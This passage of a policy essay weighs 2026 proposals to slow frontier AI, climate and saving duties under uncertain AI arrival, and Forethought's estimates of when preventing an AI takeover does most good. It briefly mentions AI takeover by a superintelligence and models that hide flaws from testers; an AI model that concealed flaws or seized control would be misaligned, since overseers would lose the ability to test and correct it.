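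Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, warn that governments that act too early may lock in badly designed rules, while those that act too late may lose the ability to govern the technology. They recommend that governments now build up their ability to act. But a law is usually easier to undo than a technology. A later Congress could repeal the permanent ban on superintelligent AI that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed for the United States, but nobody could undo a takeover by a superintelligence.

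### Testing the proposals of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Its main request was for the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The signers said that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026), but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

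The new tools would give people the option to wait, which is valuable even if nobody uses it. In the example of the downloadable model, waiting to learn the truth was worth 32 more than publishing at once. If there were a 5% chance that someone would need to wait and could do so only with the new tools, the tools would be worth 5% of 32, or 1.6. The request closes off few options, but the tools alone would not reveal dangers or make anyone respond to them.

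In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law that would stop companies from using a much more capable model to improve its successors for perhaps 60 to 90 days, so that humans have time to study the new model. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

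Testers would examine the actual model, and Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have a real system to study. But three months may be too short to find flaws that a model hides or that appear only after long use. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, says there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be enough for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block dangerous training and releases. Without that power, the wait could end on schedule whatever the testers found.

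The United States would probably keep its lead despite the wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) estimates that even if the rule applied to every improvement from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months.

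Such a short delay is easy to justify even if we count only people alive today. Suppose AI could prevent half of all deaths as soon as it arrived, which is very optimistic. A five-month delay would then result in about 13 million more deaths, but it would still save lives on balance if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.16 percentage points. If AI could prevent only 1% of deaths, a cut of about 0.003 percentage points would be enough.

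Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks it is far too short. He believes making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead, so he wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate with China. Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. Much of their disagreement is about how long it will take to learn enough. One country can wait alone if a few extra months are enough, but if it takes many years, someone else could end up making the decision.

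David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would benefit the companies it is supposed to restrain. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that big companies can afford the fixed costs of complying, while businesses that make many small custom models cannot. If he is right, the plan could help a few companies entrench their power, one of the outcomes it ought to prevent. His objection is stronger against audits and paperwork than against the waiting period. Amodei would apply the rules only to frontier companies, and a forced wait would hurt the leader most, because its rivals could use the time to catch up.

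Nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call on 9 November. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories promised to publish the non-sensitive results of safety evaluations and to share information about serious incidents. Developers also promised to maintain ways of shutting down their models, even during training. These commitments should produce information and make a response possible, but no particular finding would oblige anyone to shut down a model. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA says the agreement lacks teeth.

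A bill before the US Congress, the Frontier Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", WLRN reports. The word "imminent" is a weakness, because waiting is most valuable while there is still time to learn. As of 2 December, VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws since Amodei first called for a slowdown in September.

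British Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to persuade the G20 to agree to a "Manchester Compact" on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists its aims, which include making sure that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers report incidents quickly, and that independent experts can check developers' work. The G20 includes the United States and China, so an agreement there could greatly reduce the danger that one country's caution helps a less careful rival. But President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

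The summit's date is also a problem. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* says it will take place on 27 and 28 November 2027. Under Lifland and colleagues' November forecast, AI may already outperform top human experts by then. Burnham accepts that the world cannot wait for the summit before acting.

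## Climate, saving and other slow-paying duties when AI may arrive first

A summit in November 2027 may come too late to affect how transformative AI arrives. Some duties take decades to benefit anyone, and AI may arrive before then. Most of the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted today will come after 2038, the median arrival date in Ord's forecast.

By 2100, transformative AI might have undone most of the climate damage, for instance by making it cheap to remove carbon dioxide from the air. It might have killed everyone, leaving nobody for today's emissions cuts to protect. Or it might not have arrived, and then people will need the cuts as much as they would have without it.

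### How much of a climate policy's value is left

Suppose a government can cut emissions now to reduce climate damage in 2100. The table gives each outcome an assumed probability and shows how much of the damage the cuts could still prevent.

| Outcome by 2100 | Probability | Damage that remains | Share of the cuts' value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has not arrived | 12% | 100% | 12% |
| AI has arrived and humanity is extinct | 8% | none | 0% |
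| AI has arrived and humanity has survived | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| Total | 100% | | 36% |

The cuts keep 0.12 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 36% of the value they would have if nobody expected AI. Before any discount for growth, a cut is therefore worth making only if it would otherwise have returned more than about 2.8 times its cost. The 12% is close to Ord's forecast of a 10% chance that AI will take more than a century.

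The answer depends mostly on the 30%:

| Damage that remains if AI arrives and humanity survives | Value the cuts keep |
|---|---|
| 0% | 12% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 30% | 36% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 100% | 92% |
| 130% | 116% |

The extinction risk matters much less. If humanity were sure to survive AI's arrival, the emissions cuts would keep 38% of their value instead of 36%. If AI made climate damage more than 10% worse, its expected arrival would be a reason to cut emissions more.

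A figure of 30% could mean that AI reliably removes 70% of the damage. It could also mean that there is a 70% chance that AI removes all of it and a 30% chance that it removes none, perhaps because governments never agree to use what AI invents. The expected damage is the same, but in the second case a government that relied on AI would expose people in 2100 to a 36% chance of the full damage. Anyone who thinks we owe future people a decent standard of living should find the second case much more worrying, because people might still live decently with 30% of the damage but not with all of it.

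Preventing harm before AI arrives matters as much as it would without AI, because AI that arrives in 2040 can't bring back someone killed by a heatwave in 2031. Suppose a fifth of the benefit of cutting emissions comes before arrival, and the rest keeps 36% of its value. The cuts then keep 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.36 = 49% of their value. A city's cooling centres might deliver nine-tenths of their benefit before arrival, so they would keep 94% of their value. The prospect of AI is therefore a reason to spend relatively more on protecting people from heat and floods over the next few decades, and on cutting pollutants that do their harm quickly.

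Some early emissions also cause harm that AI may be unable to reverse. An ice sheet that has begun an unstoppable collapse could keep melting for centuries after AI arrives, and an extinct species may be gone for good. These losses belong in the 30% and are a reason not to set that figure too low.

Even if 36% is right, it doesn't follow that polluters owe future people only 36% as much, because the figure measures how much good the cuts can be expected to do. A factory owner who poisons a river, expecting the town downstream to install a filter before anyone drinks the water, still puts the townspeople at risk. The likely filter affects how much the owner must spend to avoid that risk, but it doesn't give the owner the right to impose it.

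### AI could make the damage worse

In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) add AI to DICE, a well-known model of the economy and the climate. In the first version, AI affects growth about as much as earlier computing and communications technology did. In the second, it works like a new industrial revolution, and income per person grows by 4.1% a year in 2100 instead of 1.8%. If climate policy stays weak, AI adds 0.1°C to warming by 2100 in the first version. In the second, it adds 0.8°C, for a total of 4.2°C. The increase comes partly from data centres and partly from the rest of the economy, which produces more and burns more fuel.

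The model also gives the social cost of carbon, the dollar value of the harm from one more tonne of emissions. For a tonne emitted in 2025 under weak policy, modest AI lowers this cost from $84 to $61 because it helps people adapt, with better flood warnings, for example. That leaves 73% of the harm. If 73% replaces 30% in the example, the cuts keep 70% of their value instead of 36%.

With revolutionary AI, the cost of a tonne emitted in 2050 rises from $166 to $425. Part of this increase is because richer people have more to lose in money terms, so it overstates the loss of well-being. But the increase still suggests that explosive growth need not make climate policy pointless.

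To cancel out its own emissions, revolutionary AI would have to cut the economy's carbon intensity (emissions per unit of output) by about 90%, which Ye and colleagues consider probably unrealistic. An AI that could do most scientific research might manage it, but only if people used its inventions, which climate policy would make more likely. Climate costs cancel about a quarter of the economic gains from revolutionary AI under weak policy, but about 1% under the best carbon tax.

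### Leaving the problem to AI

Some technology executives expect AI to deal with climate change. Elsayed-Ali (2025) quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman, who imagines AI "fixing the climate", and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, who would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". Schmidt argues that the world is not organised to meet its climate goals anyway. Marcus, in *Eric Schmidt’s Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, points out that Schmidt has a large financial stake in AI companies.

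Schmidt's reason for his bet also counts against it, because governments that are too disorganised to build wind farms may also be too disorganised to deploy whatever AI designs. Even if he is right that nobody should constrain AI, governments can still tax carbon. Most of the people who would be harmed if the bet failed are not yet born, so they can't agree to it.

The preprint *Climate Research Agendas Should Account for Anticipated AI Risks* argues that dangers from AI could arrive sooner than many effects of climate change, and sets out three broad scenarios for climate researchers to consider. It does not recommend any single response, but discusses changes to how researchers communicate and train graduate students, and how they might work with AI safety researchers. This is sensible advice for people who don't know which scenario they are in. A doctoral student who starts in 2027 will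 finish in the early 2030s, and it would be odd either to plan her training as if AI could not affect her work or to close the programme.

A stronger claim, common among people who try to do as much good as possible, is that AI makes nearly all other work useless. Rethink Priorities' *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless?* considers three arguments for it: that AI will solve our other problems, that it will kill us all, and that it will change the world so much that we should save our resources until the changes settle.

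Rethink Priorities, a research group, replies that many problems persist for reasons other than a lack of ideas. Drugs can already control HIV, but political changes in the United States removed much of the support for getting them to patients. The group cites an estimate that this kind of political failure will cause 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030. Some problems, such as malaria, have no defenders, but where a solution has opponents, they will have AI too. Meat companies may use it to defend factory farming, and oil companies could use it to defend oil, so climate policy is probably harder to hand over to AI than drug discovery.

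A 10% risk of extinction removes only a tenth of the value of other work. If a field stops hiring until the future is clearer, its experts leave, and they may be needed when AI arrives. The group also recalls that Bertrand Russell predicted in 1951 that, unless something unforeseeable happened, the century would end with humanity extinct, reduced to barbarism, or under one world government. Abandoning ordinary diplomacy because of that prediction would have been a serious mistake.

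A commenter suggests a more moderate claim, that AI reduces the value of other work by 50–90%. The 64% loss in the climate example falls within that range. The group answers that no single figure fits all work, because AI makes some work more valuable. For example, if AI teaches people how to build biological weapons, it becomes more important to stop them from buying the ingredients. The reduction also depends on how soon the work helps people. Another commenter notes that malaria nets last only about three years. On Ord's forecast, there is a 10% chance that AI will arrive in that time, so it can reduce the value of a net bought today by at most a tenth.

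The best objection to this reply is that work on AI may be far more important even if other work keeps all its value. Rethink Priorities mostly leaves that comparison aside. The comparison matters a great deal to a donor who can give to either cause, but it matters less for a duty not to harm people, since giving money to AI safety research doesn't entitle the factory owner to keep poisoning the river.

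### What we owe heirs who may be far richer

Saving raises a similar question, because our heirs may be too rich to need what we save. Suppose people would be 20 times richer than we are with AI and about as rich as us without it. With η = 1, an extra dollar does a twentieth as much good for someone 20 times richer. Given the probabilities from the climate example, a dollar that reaches people in 2100 does, in expectation, 0.12 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 16% as much good as it would if AI were certain not to arrive.

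Rawls's account of saving leads to a different conclusion because it aims to secure just institutions, not to make heirs as well off as possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his just savings principle has two stages. In the accumulation stage, a generation must save if its successors need the savings to establish just institutions. In the steady-state stage, just institutions are secure and justice requires no further net saving. People must still preserve those institutions, and Rawls adds that they should leave their descendants at least the equivalent of what they received.

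Rawls derives his just savings principle from an imagined agreement among people who know they all belong to one generation, but not which one. At first he assumed they would agree to save because they cared about their descendants. He later replaced this assumption with a requirement that they choose a principle they would want every earlier generation to have followed.

That test is useful for a generation that expects AI to make its heirs rich. In the 1950s, some people expected nuclear power to make electricity almost free. If they had let their power stations and railways decay because they expected their grandchildren to be rich, we would have inherited run-down infrastructure and still had to pay for electricity. We would not want them to have neglected their heirs for that reason, so we should not do so ourselves.

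Suppose a generation inherits houses, farms and power stations worth 100, and consumes 40 because it expects AI to multiply whatever remains by 20. Its heirs will have 1,200 if AI arrives and goes well, but only 60 if it never comes. On the probabilities above, the average is more than 900. But heirs who receive 60 have less than the previous generation inherited, and the high average doesn't compensate them.

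One could object that it is unfair to ask poor people to save for heirs who will probably be far richer. This objection is strong against a rule that demands large additions to wealth, as some versions of the Ramsey rule do. It is weaker against Rawls, because a society with secure institutions only has to maintain what it received, and its richer members can pay. It is harder to say how small the chance of no AI would have to be before people could ignore it, and the principle gives no obvious answer.

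AI could also increase what Rawls's principle requires. A generation that left its heirs 20 times richer but under a permanent tyranny would have failed them, because they would not have just institutions. A country in the steady-state stage might have to spend heavily on courts, elections and control of its own AI systems just to preserve the institutions it has. On this view, the prospect of AI shifts the duty from money towards institutions. The principle offers little help with extinction, however, because it concerns what one generation leaves to the next and assumes there will be a next one.

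Norway's sovereign wealth fund now covers about 20% of the national budget and is meant to support later generations as oil and gas production declines, according to Yusuf, Mueller-Kaler and Lozano-Jaramillo in *Governing AI for the Future of Humanity*. A fund like this could do the most good if transformative AI never arrives. But if its managers invested mainly in AI companies, it would probably be worth the most if transformative AI did arrive, when Norwegians would need the money least.

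### What states promised in 2024

The United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* is the broadest official statement of what governments think they owe people not yet born. All 193 member states adopted it in September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future. It defines future generations as "all those generations that do not yet exist, and who will inherit this planet".

In the UN Declaration on Future Generations, states pledged to safeguard the needs and interests of future generations. They committed, among other things, to settle conflicts peacefully, end poverty and act urgently on climate change. To do this, governments are supposed to use forecasts, assess the long-term impact of their policies and prepare for future global shocks. They will review progress at a meeting during the General Assembly's 83rd session, which begins in September 2028. The declaration is not a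 treaty, and it contains no targets or penalties. The states agreed only to "take note" of a proposal to appoint a special envoy for future generations.

The declaration does not mention artificial intelligence by name. Its nearest commitment is to use the benefits of "existing, new and emerging technologies" and reduce their risks through effective governance. It does not mention human extinction either, and its definition of future generations assumes that they will inherit the planet. The declaration therefore suits problems like climate change, where people will exist but may live badly. It is much less useful for deciding what governments owe to people who may never exist.

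States dealt with AI in the Global Digital Compact, a separate annex adopted on the same day. Global Issues' *Pact for the Future* (2024) describes it as the first truly worldwide agreement on the international regulation of AI. The Compact obliges governments to set up an impartial scientific panel on AI and to begin discussing AI governance within the UN. Yusuf and colleagues found in 2025 that nobody had yet tried to reconcile the two annexes, and proposed a global network that would use forecasting methods to connect them.

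States could connect them simply by including AI in the impact assessments they have already promised. For example, a finance ministry assessing a 50-year pension plan could test it against transformative AI arriving early, late or not at all. The declaration allows this but doesn't require it.

### Planning for both early and late arrival

People who want to help future generations also have to divide their efforts between preparing for AI that arrives soon and AI that takes decades. Ord recommends hedging against early arrival, because the world would be least prepared for it. He suggests giving it somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify.

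A simple model can be used to estimate how much effort to aim at early arrival. Suppose early arrival has a 20% chance, and each doubling of the effort aimed at a scenario brings the same gain. If effort is equally useful in both scenarios, the best share for early arrival is 20%. If effort does twice as much good when AI arrives early, the best share rises to (0.2 × 2)/(0.2 × 2 + 0.8), or 33%, which still leaves two-thirds for late arrival.

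Ord thinks governments, universities and civil society do too little of this hedging. People who work on AI safety may do too much, betting on early arrival instead of insuring against it. If AI arrives in 2035, different companies may lead the field, China may make its own advanced chips, and unemployment may have changed what voters will accept. A plan that depends on who runs today's AI companies could then be worthless. Ord also warns against compromising one's values to please the people now in charge, and against predictions that would discredit the field if AI came late.

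Slow projects can do a lot of good if there is time for them. In 2009, Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members promise to give much of their income to effective charities. More than 10,000 people have since joined. Ord nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk, because he feared AGI was too close.

Ord now thinks that fear was exaggerated. A book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He puts the chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years at about one in five, so a new book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. If it would do twice as much good as the author's next-best project, it is still clearly the better choice.

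The 80% is probably too high for a book whose influence lasts. Suppose half of its effect came after five years and the other half after twelve, when Ord's forecast gives AI a 50% chance of having arrived. The book would then keep 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 65% of its value. The figure also depends heavily on the forecast. Kokotajlo's median in March was 2030, which means a book that took five years to have its effect would keep less than half its value, and some forecasts have moved earlier since then.

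Another reason to prefer quick projects, which Ord mentions, is that few people work on AI safety now and many more may do so later. This can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. Suppose a book would be worth 100 if AI left time for it, and its expected value is 80 given the risk that AI arrives first. A quick project would be worth 45 if it began five years from now. If it does twice as much good today because the field is so small, it is worth 90 and is the better choice.

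Ord guesses that a person whose best option would take five to ten years to produce results should stay with it about half the time. This applies to careers in general, so it can't settle any particular case, but it is a useful corrective for someone who assumes that slow work is never worth starting.

### When effort does the most good

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a research note published in January 2026, compares how much good people can do if AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, regardless of how likely each scenario is.

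People often argue that work aimed at the earliest arrival date does the most good, because few others are doing it and the risk of an AI takeover is higher if AI arrives early. This argument leaves out how good the future would be without a takeover. According to the note, the value of preventing a takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good that future would be, so prevention achieves less if the world is likely to go badly in some other way.

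Two researchers, whom the note calls Mia and Will, estimate how likely a "near-best" future is if no takeover occurs. They multiply four probabilities, each assuming the earlier dangers in the list have been avoided. The table shows Mia's figures and both researchers' results.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 75% |
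| No other catastrophe ruins the future | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| People's values develop well and they manage to cooperate | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| Value of the future, Mia | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Value of the future, Will | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

(Mia's rounded figures for 2045 multiply to 0.16, slightly more than the 0.14 in the note.)

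On Mia's figures, preventing a takeover is worth about 1.3 times as much in 2035 as in 2027 (0.27/0.21). On Will's, it is worth about 1.5 times as much. Someone who could reduce the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do more good by working on the 2027 scenario only if she could reduce the risk there by more than about 1.3 points on Mia's figures, or 1.5 on Will's.

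Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately may well meet that condition, but donors probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a year or two. The note therefore advises donors to focus on dates closer to 2035. For work that would improve the future in other ways, such as preventing a coup, it tentatively favours later dates, because humanity is then more likely to have avoided a takeover and so be able to benefit.

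These conclusions still need to be combined with the probability of each date. Suppose someone could reduce takeover risk by two points if AI research is automated by 2027, or by one point if it is automated around 2035. If the chances of those dates are 20% and 40%, Mia's figures give 0.2 × 2 × 0.21 = 0.084 for the early date and 0.4 × 1 × 0.27 = 0.108 for the later one, so the 2035 scenario is the better one to work on. If the two probabilities are reversed, the 2027 scenario is better, by 0.168 to 0.054.

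Mia describes most of her estimates as guesses that are hard to explain, and both researchers say they could easily have put 2027 ahead on another day. The estimates also depend a good deal on China, whose influence over AI the researchers expect to grow with time. They put the chance of extreme concentration of power at about 50% if China gains a decisive lead. Someone who thought that chance was lower would rate the later dates more highly.

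The moral assumptions matter as much as the political ones. The calculation assigns value only to near-best futures, so a world in which everyone is free and comfortable has no value if it falls well short of the best one possible. Few accounts of what we owe future people are that demanding. If the duty is mainly to spare them a tyranny, the first row of the table matters most. On that row alone, preventing a takeover in 2035 would be worth only about 5% more than preventing one in 2027 on Mia's figures, and 8% more on Will's.
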